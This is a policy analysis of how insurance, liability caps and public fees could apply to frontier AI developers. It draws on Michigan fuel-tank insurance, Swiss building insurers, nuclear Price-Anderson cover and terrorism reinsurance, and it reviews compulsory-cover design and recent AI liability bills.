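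Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 and 1989 to cover leaks from fuel tanks. Owners typically paid such funds $100 a year per tank, and a tax of about 1 cent a gallon on fuel covered most of the cost. An owner with a rusting 30-year-old tank paid the same as one with a new double-walled tank. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

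Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Almost every owner had used the state fund while it was open, because taxpayers bore most of the cost. In Michigan, safe and risky owners then had to leave the fund at the same time, so the selection problem in the Kansas study doesn't arise.

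| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–1994 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against rust or close them. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. With about 26,000 facilities in Michigan, that is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, this saved about $400 million.

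Those totals assume that without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's. Michigan started with a higher rate, so it may have had further to fall. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 leaks per 100 facilities, and private insurance would have prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200. The actual rate was 27 percent below 3.50, so the effect is large under either assumption.

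### How premiums changed what owners did

The private insurers based their premiums on things they could easily check. In 2004, Zurich charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10 to 20 percent. Yin and colleagues also report that in 1997, three insurers charged between $825 and $1,350 for a typical station with three new fibreglass tanks and modern monitoring. If the three tanks were unprotected steel from 1975, one insurer refused cover and the others charged $3,800 and $5,610.

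These differences were large enough to influence a small business. A privately insured owner with three single-walled tanks aged 25 could save about $3,300 on the next year's premium by replacing them immediately. Waiting a year would save about $2,700, mostly in interest, if the work cost $100,000. This owner would therefore do better to replace the tanks immediately, while one in a state fund would do better to wait. Premiums could also affect the choice of tank. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting later savings.

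Owners seem to have responded as this arithmetic predicts. At facilities that stayed open throughout the study, the average number of tanks more than 20 years old held steady in Michigan but rose 31 percent in Illinois and 15 percent in Indiana. These facilities accounted for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois.

The other half came from facilities that closed. Michigan and Illinois lost almost the same share of their facilities, but those that closed in Michigan had leaked much more often. Private insurance thus appears to have made the businesses that stayed open more careful and driven out some of the most dangerous ones. Ideally, a fee for AI developers would do both.

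### Other explanations for the fall in leaks

Only Michigan changed its system, so anything else that happened there at about the same time could have affected the result. The study's margins of error allow for mistakes in the records but not for this possibility.

According to a chronology by Michigan's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board (2013), the fund's administrator warned owners in 1992 that it would stop accepting claims after 90 days. The state rescued the fund the next year, but the warning gave owners a reason to look for leaks and report them quickly, which could have raised the number of reports in the years before the switch. Yin and colleagues left 1995 out of their averages, which excludes any last-minute rush that year but not an earlier one.

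In 1995 and 1996 Michigan also changed its rules on who was liable for leaks and how thoroughly they had to clean them up. Owners no longer needed the state's approval before starting work, and the required clean-up depended more on the danger at each site. The new rules could have changed how owners looked for leaks or managed their tanks. The strongest evidence that premiums mattered is that Michigan's owners got rid of old tanks faster than owners elsewhere, and neither alternative explanation accounts for that very well.

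Private insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, because reporting one raised their premiums, but Yin and colleagues doubt that owners hid more of them. An owner who concealed a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and losing cover. State inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of facilities a year in Michigan and Illinois, and regulators checked the ground for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. EPA officials told the researchers they had no evidence that privately insured owners reported less.

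However, an owner who expects the insurer to refuse a claim has less reason to report it. In a 2009 survey by Michigan's environment department, 20 owners described claims they had made on private policies. Insurers had paid ten in full, refused seven and partly refused three. Only 62 of the 556 owners who received the survey replied, so these figures are weak evidence of how common refusals were.

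Missing records are a smaller problem. Installation dates were missing for 53 percent of tanks in Illinois and 64 percent in Indiana, compared with 14 percent in Michigan, so the researchers had to estimate when many facilities were active. This makes their breakdown of the causes less certain but doesn't affect the count of leaks.

### Ownership or risk pricing

When Michigan closed its fund, it replaced a public insurer with private ones, a flat charge with risk-priced premiums, and a monopoly with competition. The study can't separate the effects of these changes statistically. Pricing probably mattered most, because tank owners replaced the kinds of tank that had become expensive to insure.

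A public fund could also have based its charges on a tank's age and construction. Officials already kept records of most tanks, and they could recognise a double-walled tank as easily as an underwriter could. In the 1990s Maine's public fund made an owner's deductible depend on how well the tank met design and monitoring standards. But Yin and colleagues knew of no state fund that charged an owner more after a leak, which is probably the simplest form of risk pricing.

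State funds may have enforced their conditions less strictly than private insurers. They could often refuse to pay owners who had broken the technical rules, but an EPA official told the researchers that administrators were reluctant to do so. Refusing would have left leaked petrol in the ground, and owners and legislators had come to see payment as an entitlement. A private insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so owners had more reason to believe it would. A government that indemnified AI developers could be similarly reluctant to withhold payment from a careless developer whose victims needed the money.

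The Michigan insurers also avoided the main failure of cyber insurers, which was to set premiums by easily verified facts, such as a customer's size, that were poor indicators of its precautions. For fuel tanks, easily verified facts such as age and material largely were the precautions. A study of several hundred facilities in California found that more than three-quarters of leaks occurred in tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Because these facts cost very little to check, the insurers could compete for customers and still price risk reasonably well. AI insurers would need an equally cheap and reliable way to judge a developer's care, which computing power does not provide.

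### Michigan's return to a public fund

Yin and colleagues hoped other researchers would repeat their test, because nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007. More than 30 states still ran funds when the study appeared. Such funds have paid about $20 billion for clean-ups since 2002, according to the EPA's *State Financial Assurance Funds*.

Michigan went back to a public fund. In 2013 its advisory board concluded that a fund would protect health and the environment more reliably than private insurance. Six of the board's nine members came from fuel companies or their trade associations, which stood to save on premiums. They also had a legitimate grievance, because the state had kept collecting 7/8 of a cent per gallon after closing the old fund and had spent much of the money on things such as air quality programmes and unrelated debt.

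The board cited an EPA study of 25 private policies from 12 insurers. The policies generally met federal requirements but could leave expensive gaps in coverage. One covered only leaks that began after August 2002, though the oldest tank dated from 1961. Another 22 excluded losses caused by breaking environmental laws. An insurer can therefore encourage prevention while paying for fewer of the accidents that still happen. The EPA called its findings on whether insurance worked "inconclusive", partly because insurers wouldn't supply data on their claims.

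The new fund opened on 30 December 2014. Its charges are still mostly flat, but under the law described in the Michigan Legislature's *Underground Storage Tanks* (2015), owners had to pay the first $50,000 of each claim. That is 40 percent of an average $125,000 clean-up, so an owner who could pay it still had a substantial reason to prevent leaks. Owners with fewer than eight tanks could reduce the deductible to $15,000, or 12 percent, by paying $500 a year per tank. Two years later the state lowered the deductibles. GGTM Law's *Michigan Underground Storage Tank Cleanup Fund Amended* (2017) called this good news for tank owners.

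A flat-rate fund was also less risky for Michigan by 2013. The state had more than 72,000 working underground storage tanks in 1991 but fewer than 19,000 in 2013, and officials rated 62 percent of the remaining tanks as low risk. Pricing that ignores risk does less harm once owners have installed equipment that will stay safe for decades. AI developers replace their models much more often than owners replace tanks, so an early period of risk-based pricing wouldn't protect the public for long.

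### Building insurance in Switzerland

In 19 of Switzerland's 26 cantons, a non-profit public monopoly insures every building against fire and natural hazards, while private insurers compete in the other seven. The economist Thomas von Ungern-Sternberg compared the two systems in *The Limits of Competition* (1996). He found that the public monopolies charged 70 percent less for very similar cover, spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower rates of damage. A major reason for the price difference was that private insurers spent more on sales and administration.

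Insurers' efficiency is harder to compare than their prices. The usual measure is the share of premiums paid out in claims, but it can be misleading. If running a policy costs 50 francs a year and expected claims are 100 francs, an insurer that charges 150 francs pays out 67 percent. In a more dangerous area with expected claims of 200 francs, the same insurer would charge 250 francs and pay out 80 percent without being any more efficient. A single bad storm would also raise its payout share for a year.

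Jametti and von Ungern-Sternberg corrected for both problems with data on 19 Swiss insurers and found the public ones about 20 percent more cost-efficient. That explains only a small part of the 70 percent price difference. If a private insurer charged 100 francs, a public insurer that was 20 percent more efficient would charge 80 for the same risk. A price of 30 would also require either expected damage more than 60 percent lower or large profits among the private insurers. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that lower damage accounts for much of the price difference.

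It is less certain that prevention caused the lower damage. Several of the cantons with private insurance, such as Uri and Valais, are in the Alps, where avalanches and floods are common, so buildings there might suffer more damage no matter who insured them. Unlike Michigan, these cantons didn't switch systems during the comparison, so researchers can't compare damage before and after a change. The public monopolies' greater spending on fire prevention is stronger evidence that they behaved differently, because terrain doesn't explain it as easily.

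A monopoly insurer has good reason to spend more on prevention. Suppose better fire engines would cost 10 million francs a year and prevent 20 million francs of insured damage. An insurer that covers every building in the canton should buy them. If five competing insurers each cover a fifth of the buildings, each saves only 4 million in claims. None would pay for the engines alone, and each would prefer the other four to buy them.

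A monopoly insurer also keeps its customers, so if it helps pay for a flood barrier that lasts 30 years, it will have lower claims for 30 years. A competing insurer might lose the customer to a rival the next year. Competing insurers can also profit by selecting houses that are already safe instead of reducing the risk to the houses they insure. *State Intervention on the Market for Natural Damage Insurance in Europe*, which draws on studies of five countries, recommends an important role for public monopolies partly because they have less scope to choose which risks they insure.

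This reasoning applies to any insurer that covers the whole market, including a private one. It doesn't prove that a monopoly will use its advantage, since a non-profit insurer could spend its savings on comfortable offices. The Swiss evidence suggests that the public insurers did better than that, but most of it comes from one economist and his colleagues. These insurers also promote their model abroad. Their foundation funded *Disaster Insurance in Switzerland* (Jarzabkowski, Cacciatori and colleagues, 2022) and gave the project's objective as "international attention for the Swiss system".

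### Inspectors and fees at nuclear plants

Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear plants have paid both private insurers and the government for covering the same risk. Private insurers cover the first part of the damage from an accident, and the original law had the government indemnify operators for losses above that.

The private insurers pool their cover through American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on liability insurance for US nuclear plants. Accidents are too rare for the pool to rely on past claims, so it sends specialised engineers to inspect each plant and works out how an accident could happen. It adjusts premiums by an engineering rating and gives operators its inspectors' reports and recommendations. Trout argues that the monopoly helps because there is no rival to copy the pool's safety advice or take customers who dislike a demanding inspection.

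The law set the federal indemnity fee at $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce, regardless of how well its operator ran it. The operator of a large reactor that could produce 3 million kilowatts of heat would owe $90,000 a year.

Congress chose a flat fee even though the government licensed and inspected reactors, and so had much of the information it needed to charge bad operators more.

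The nuclear record can't show how much safer the engineering rating made plants. Operators faced private inspections, federal regulation and the flat fee together, so there was no group of plants without private insurance to compare them with. The rating may also have mattered less than the inspections. If a plant paid $1 million a year in premiums, a 20 percent discount for a good rating would save it $200,000, very little for a company running a reactor.

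The institute that operators set up after Three Mile Island could apply stronger pressure. Operators that insure their property through the nuclear mutual must belong to the institute. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and the chief operating officer both lost their jobs, which a modest change in the premium would hardly have caused.

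### Which difference mattered

Private insurance did better in Michigan and public insurance did better in Switzerland, so ownership alone can't explain both results. The cases also differ in whether charges depended on risk and whether insurers competed.

| Case | Who insures | How the charge varies with risk | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fuel tanks before July 1995 | State | Flat | Monopoly in practice |
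| Michigan fuel tanks after July 1995 | Private insurers | By tank age, construction and past leaks | Competition |
| Buildings in 19 Swiss cantons | Canton | Not part of the comparison | Monopoly |
| Buildings in seven Swiss cantons | Private insurers | Not part of the comparison | Competition |
| Nuclear liability, first part of the loss | Private pool | By an engineering rating, among other things | Monopoly |
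| Nuclear liability, federal indemnity | Federal government | By reactor power only | Monopoly |

Risk pricing and monopoly probably help with different kinds of prevention. A petrol station can replace its own tank, and a lower premium rewards it for doing so. No single homeowner can pay for a town's fire brigade, but an insurer that covers the whole town may find it worthwhile to fund one. Frontier developers need both kinds of prevention, because protecting a model from thieves is mostly one company's job, while research into controlling AI systems would benefit all of them. The cases therefore suggest a single insurer, or a small number that cooperate, with premiums that reflect each developer's precautions, although none of the cases tests that combination against the alternatives.

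A public monopoly can charge by risk, as the FDIC does with banks. In Ohio, North Dakota, Washington and Wyoming, most employers have to buy workers' compensation from a state fund, while private insurers sell it in other states. The four state funds use experience rating, so a company pays more after its workers make more claims than expected. Simply comparing injuries across states wouldn't show which system is safer, because a state with more mining or logging will have more injuries under either system.

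Experience rating works because injuries are frequent. A large factory may have several claims a year, so its insurer soon learns whether it is more dangerous than similar factories. An AI developer could be very careless for a decade without causing a catastrophe, and its insurer could not detect this from its claims record.

The same rarity would prevent researchers from repeating the Michigan study with AI. Michigan's facilities had well over 1,000 leaks a year before the switch, enough to reveal a change of 20 percent. If five developers each had a 0.2 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes over 14 years would be 0.14. Halving the risk would lower it to 0.07. In either case there would most likely be no catastrophes, so researchers couldn't tell whether insurance had reduced the risk.

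Fuel tank insurers also covered most of the harm their customers were likely to cause. Their policies had to provide at least $1 million of cover per leak, and an average clean-up cost $125,000, so preventing a typical leak saved the insurer nearly the full cost. An insurer with a $2 billion policy would save at most 0.2 percent of the damage by preventing a $1 trillion AI catastrophe. The Michigan results are therefore more relevant to AI accidents that insurers can pay for than to the catastrophes a public programme would cover.

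Part of the method could still be used for AI. Yin and colleagues counted old tanks as well as leaks, and the number of old tanks showed that owners were taking more care. If one country introduced risk-priced charges for AI developers and another didn't, researchers could compare how quickly developers fixed security flaws or how often they ran dangerous tests without isolating them from the internet. This would show whether the charges changed developers' behaviour, but researchers would still have to judge how much each precaution reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

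## Who must take part

Michigan's fuel tank owners had to buy private insurance once the state fund closed. Frontier AI developers have no such duty, and few would choose to insure against a catastrophe.

### Why a voluntary scheme would fail

A developer that can lose only $100 billion gains little by buying $1 trillion of cover. For this reason, Weil doesn't expect the market to produce cover for the largest catastrophes, although he notes that some AI companies already buy insurance for their agents. Many insurers also don't want to sell catastrophe cover, and some are excluding AI even from ordinary policies.

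A voluntary pool that charged everyone the same would also suffer from adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to make a claim are the keenest to buy. Suppose five developers could each lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, and their yearly chances of causing one are 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 percent. To cover those losses, the pool would have to charge each developer the average expected loss, $200 million a year. The two safest developers expect to lose only $100 million and $150 million, so they leave. The average for the other three is $250 million, so the price rises and the next safest leaves. This continues until only the most dangerous developer remains, paying $300 million a year.

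Real companies would leave less readily, because many will pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. But they would decide based on what they believed their own risk to be. A careless developer that was sure it was safe might be among the first to leave, even though it most needs inspection.

Compulsory insurance keeps everyone in the pool, but Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that it does little unless developers also expect to be liable. If liability law has gaps or the courts rarely enforce it, premiums no longer reflect risk. A $2 billion policy for a developer with a 0.2 percent yearly chance of catastrophe has expected claims of $4 million a year. If courts would hold the developer liable for only one catastrophe in ten, expected claims fall to $400,000. Halving the chance of catastrophe then saves the insurer $200,000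 a year instead of $2 million.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But American law has few precedents on who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful its developer has to be.

Illinois considered removing much of that liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Under such a law, an insurer would owe nothing for most catastrophes, so a compulsory policy would be cheap and nearly worthless. The bill went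 back to committee in May 2026, and the law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as failed.

This problem affects a public fee less, because an agency can charge for expected harm whether or not a court would make the developer pay for it. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. This objection is serious, but it also applies to insurers, who have to set premiums before any harm occurs.

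### Two ways to compel developers

Under the public programme that Trout proposed in 2024, a developer would have to pay a fee before starting a large training run. Under compulsory private insurance, it would have to prove that it was insured, as drivers and nuclear operators already do. Under either system, someone would have to check that developers had complied.

Shipping has a good way of checking that owners are insured. CSIS explains that a tanker must have liability insurance to dock at nearly all of the world's major oil terminals, so a shipowner gains little by registering the ship in a country with lax rules. A law could similarly forbid data centres to host a large training run unless the developer proves it has paid or is insured. This would work for developers that rent computing power, but a developer with its own data centres would be checking itself, so the government would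 still need reports and inspections.

Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that bars anyone from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. Steptoe's summary of the law does not tie the fee to a developer's risk or to compensation for victims, but the law shows that a legislature is willing to make payment a condition of working on frontier models.

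An insurer can refuse to cover a reckless developer, which then can't legally train its model. A government agency that has to accept any developer that pays can't stop a reckless one, unless Congress also lets the agency refuse permission to train. But an insurer may also refuse coverage for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a shortage of capital or unfamiliarity with the technology.

### When no insurer will sell

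A legal duty to insure AI could unintentionally stop frontier development. If the law required $2 billion of cover and insurers would sell only $500 million, it would in effect ban that development. The United States and its European allies deliberately used a lack of insurance this way in 2012, when their sanctions cut off liability cover for tankers carrying Iranian crude. The tankers could no longer unload, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply.

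Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford its premium, "that is the system working". This is reasonable when the premium is high because the developer is dangerous, but it doesn't apply when no insurer will offer a policy. A developer might have a 0.2 percent yearly chance of using up a $2 billion policy and be willing to pay fifty times its expected claims, yet find no seller. The duty to insure would then stop its work, however valuable.

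Insurance regulators can allow or require insurers to form a joint underwriting association when the ordinary market doesn't supply cover that people need. Each member takes a share of every policy. If 200 insurers split a $2 billion policy equally, each would risk $10 million. Even if five developers with such policies made full claims in the same year, each insurer would lose only $50 million.

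The pool addresses the problem of unwilling insurers better than it addresses a lack of capital. If each of the five policies had a limit of $100 billion, the members would together promise $500 billion, almost half of the $1.1 trillion surplus that Trout estimates for all American property and casualty insurers. Insurers also need that surplus to cover hurricanes and fires.

Somebody would also have to set the pool's premiums. Insurers forced to join would want high premiums, while developers would lobby for low ones. If regulators set them too low, insurers would probably try to recover the losses from their other customers, so homeowners and motorists would be subsidising AI companies. A public programme doesn't need insurers to agree to take part, because the government can provide the cover itself, but taxpayers then pay for any shortfall.

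### Captives and compute thresholds

The richest developers could meet a duty to insure through captives, which are insurers they own. Trout would rule out "pure" captives, which cover only the parent. Such a captive has no outside customers to reassure, so it can accept a worse credit rating if its parent wants it to take more risk. He also thinks captives would hurt smaller developers, because if the largest companies insured themselves, the remaining market might be too small to attract insurers.

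A ban on pure captives would need careful drafting because developers could get around it. A developer could have its captive sell a few token policies to other companies, or have an outside insurer issue the required policy and pass nearly all of the risk back to the captive through reinsurance. The law could block the second route by making the outside insurer keep a minimum share of the risk.

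A developer might avoid a public fee on training by limiting the size of its training run, though its wealth wouldn't help. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If crossing that training threshold triggered a $2 billion fee, a developer just above it could avoid the whole fee by shrinking its run by 1 or 2 percent.

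An agency could remove this temptation by charging only for calculations above the threshold. At $2 billion for each additional 10²⁶ calculations, a developer whose run was 1 percent over the threshold would owe $20 million. The required insurance limit could rise gradually in the same way.

A developer might also divide its work among several subsidiaries. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines affiliates to include companies under common control, and a similar definition would let an agency add their training runs together. That definition wouldn't include an unrelated company that downloaded another developer's model and trained it further. Weil's proposed insurance policies would cover all of a developer's operations, so shrinking one training run wouldn't reduce the amount of insurance required. The law would still have to define which companies must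 carry insurance.

Even an honest developer can fall below a fixed threshold as algorithms improve. If the calculations needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ calculations in 2026 would take an eighth as many in 2029. Trout's effective compute is meant to correct for this, but officials would have to estimate how efficient each developer's secret methods were. The Future of Life Institute's second test, whether the model is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. But it can't be applied to a model that doesn't exist yet, so it suits lawsuits after a disaster better than a fee due before training.

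### Foreign developers and downloadable models

A country can require foreign developers to take part as a condition of doing business there, as oil terminals do with foreign tankers. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill on product liability, would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States, according to the text on the Senate Judiciary Committee website. Victims could then serve a lawsuit on the agent, but an American court might still be unable to reach any money to pay them. Proof of insurance from an approved insurer would give victims a source of payment that the court could reach.

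Controlling access to the market works poorly against a developer that publishes its model's weights. Americans can use the model, and criminals can use it against them, even if the developer has no American customers or data centres.

A national scheme that reaches only domestic developers can do less about misuse when downloadable models are close behind the best closed ones, so more of the risk falls outside the scheme.

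If an American scheme prevented all misuse of American models, but a developer outside the scheme published a comparable model six months later, a criminal planning a cyberattack could wait and download that one. Defenders could use the six months to fix weaknesses, but much of the danger from misuse would remain. An agency would also have to account for this when setting fees, because a safeguard that only delays attackers by six months warrants a smaller fee reduction than one that stops them permanently.

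The lag matters less if the main danger is that a developer loses control of a new and unusually capable system inside its own company. In that case, a scheme that includes the leading closed developers covers a larger share of the risk.

The scheme can require domestic developers that publish weights to take part, but these developers can't control what users do with the model. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold them strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by modified versions. An insurer can normally respond to bad behaviour by refusing to renew a policy, but a published model would remain online.

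Before release, the developer would therefore need to buy cover for all five years. With only a one-year policy, it might go bankrupt in the second year and leave victims in the third with nobody to pay them. If an insurer expected a 1 percent chance each year of a $300 million claim, the five-year price before expenses would be about $15 million.

If no insurer would sell five-year cover, American developers would have to stop publishing powerful models. This would hurt researchers and businesses that rely on them, and it would do little for safety if developers elsewhere kept publishing equally powerful ones. Other countries, including China, would need to impose similar duties to close that gap. CSIS reports that China's government has announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses cheaper and easier to get, but they are meant to speed up AI adoption.

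### Small developers and competition

A fixed minimum for cover would burden small companies most. If a $2 billion policy cost 10 percent of its limit, the $200 million premium would be about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue, at its pace in the first half of 2026. The same premium would be twice the yearly revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million.

Trout suggests that if the duty extended to smaller developers, the required cover could grow with their activity. The Future of Life Institute would exempt start-ups, university researchers and businesses that merely use a frontier model. It would also void contracts that force those businesses to indemnify the frontier developer, because such contracts could make them pay for a catastrophe they had little ability to prevent.

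But small developers also have the fewest assets to lose if they cause harm. A company with $50 million of assets that causes $1 billion of damage can pay for only a twentieth of it. Exempting small developers makes sense while dangerous models cost far more to train than they can afford, but that becomes less certain as better algorithms lower the cost of training.

Compulsory insurance could also protect established developers from new rivals. If the only insurer were a mutual owned by five leading companies, they could keep out a sixth by refusing to cover it or by quoting a price it could not afford, and present the decision as prudent. A joint underwriting association that had to accept every applicant meeting published standards would make this harder, as would a public programme open to anyone who paid the fee.

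### Bills and laws in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026 no American law appeared to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes or to pay into a fund for victims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that dealt with liability. The law he signed in September 2025 does not focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

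Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to hold developers liable. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to bring product liability claims against companies that develop or deploy AI, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

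*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would override state AI laws. If those laws included liability rules and the federal duty were weaker, insurers' expected claims would fall even though AI was no less dangerous.

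None of these proposals centres on insurance. Weil thinks Congress could most easily add an insurance requirement by amending the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, which would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability for catastrophes, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Strict liability alone would still leave a developer unable to pay for the largest catastrophes.

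Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

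## Private cover with government behind it

No private insurer sells enough cover for a $100 billion catastrophe. Several proposals would therefore leave the first losses to insurers, make the AI industry share the next ones, and have the government pay the rest. They usually follow the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. It makes reactor operators pay for far more damage than their insurers would cover, but it commits the government to much less than people often assume.

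### Three layers of nuclear cover

The operator of a large reactor must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, raised the required amount from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. An average site paid about $1.5 million for this cover in 2025, or 0.3 percent of the limit. At the 6 to 10 percent that Trout expects insurers to charge frontier AI developers, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the nuclear policies, describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, so paying for one accident leaves less for the next.

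If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. That adds $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion. Operators pay nothing towards this second layer until an accident happens. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that they then owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

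| Damage from one accident | Who pays | When the operators pay |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's private insurers | Through yearly premiums |
| Next $15.8 billion | The operators of all 95 reactors | After the accident, in instalments |
| Above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | Never |

Congress has promised only to consider paying if the second layer runs out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes it as "committed to determine whether additional disaster relief is required". The Act gives Congress a procedure to follow but doesn't specify a source of funds. Accounts of the law still often describe the government as the third layer. Trout and colleagues do, and CSIS writes that the government "stands behind both" of the other layers.

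Operators get a much firmer promise, because the law caps what they owe at the total of the first two layers. If claims exceed that total, victims can't collect the rest from the operator and would have to rely on Congress.

The shortfall could be large. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at an American site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because the operators would contribute separately for each damaged reactor. Congress would then have to decide what to do about the remaining damage of more than $42 billion.

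The government guarantees payment for reactors below 100 megawatts. Their operators need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government covers damage above the policy, up to a total of $560 million. It also covers the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, for up to $16.6 billion per accident. The department can fine these contractors for safety violations, though it can't fine a non-profit contractor more than its management fee.

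### What the liability cap is worth

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because without it operators would have to insure against larger accidents or risk more of their own money. Supporters reply that the law gives victims an assured source of payment at little cost to taxpayers, whereas ordinary lawsuits might pay slowly or not at all. Trout and colleagues add that the law has earned the government a modest profit.

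The profit is weak evidence of the subsidy's size, because even an insurer that charges almost nothing to cover rare disasters makes a profit until one happens. No accident has yet cost more than the private layer covers, and the most expensive one, at Three Mile Island, cost insurers about $71 million.

A better measure is the expected damage above the cap, but estimates of it vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell calculated in 1990 that the cap was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office put that value at about $600,000 in 2008.

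Fairly small changes in assumptions can produce such a gap. If a single reactor caused $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would be above the cap. The cap would be worth about $740,000 a year to the reactor's operator if the yearly chance of such an accident were 1 in 100,000, and $7.4 million if it were 1 in 10,000. Decades of operation without such an accident can't show which probability is closer to the truth. The operator gets this benefit whether Congress or the victims bear the excess.

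The same cap would be worth far more to an AI developer with a 0.2 percent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Its expected damage above the $16.3 billion cap would be nearly $2 billion a year.

### The terrorism programme

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 supports insurers rather than the companies that might cause harm. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government reimburses them for part of what they pay out after a major attack. Insurers pay no premium for this protection (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

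The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the terms for 2025. The programme pays only if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it collected the year before on the kinds of policy the programme covers. The government then pays 80 percent of the insurer's remaining losses. Once the industry's insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the insurers nor the government has to pay for losses above that amount.

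Suppose an insurer collected $5 billion in premiums and receives $11 billion in claims after an attack. It pays a $1 billion deductible and a fifth of the other $10 billion, for a total of $3 billion, and the government pays the remaining $8 billion. If the insurer had persuaded its customers to take precautions that reduced the damage by $1 billion, it would have saved only $200 million.

The Treasury recovers some of its money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. If insurers' own losses are below a threshold, about $53 billion in 2025, the Treasury must recover the difference and collect 140 percent of the amount due (Naamane 2025, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, GAO).

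For example, if an attack caused $40 billion of insured losses and the government paid $25 billion of them, the Treasury would have to collect $35 billion. If the losses were $90 billion and the government paid $60 billion, insurers would have borne $30 billion, $23 billion below the threshold. The Treasury would have to collect about $32 billion and could choose to recover more.

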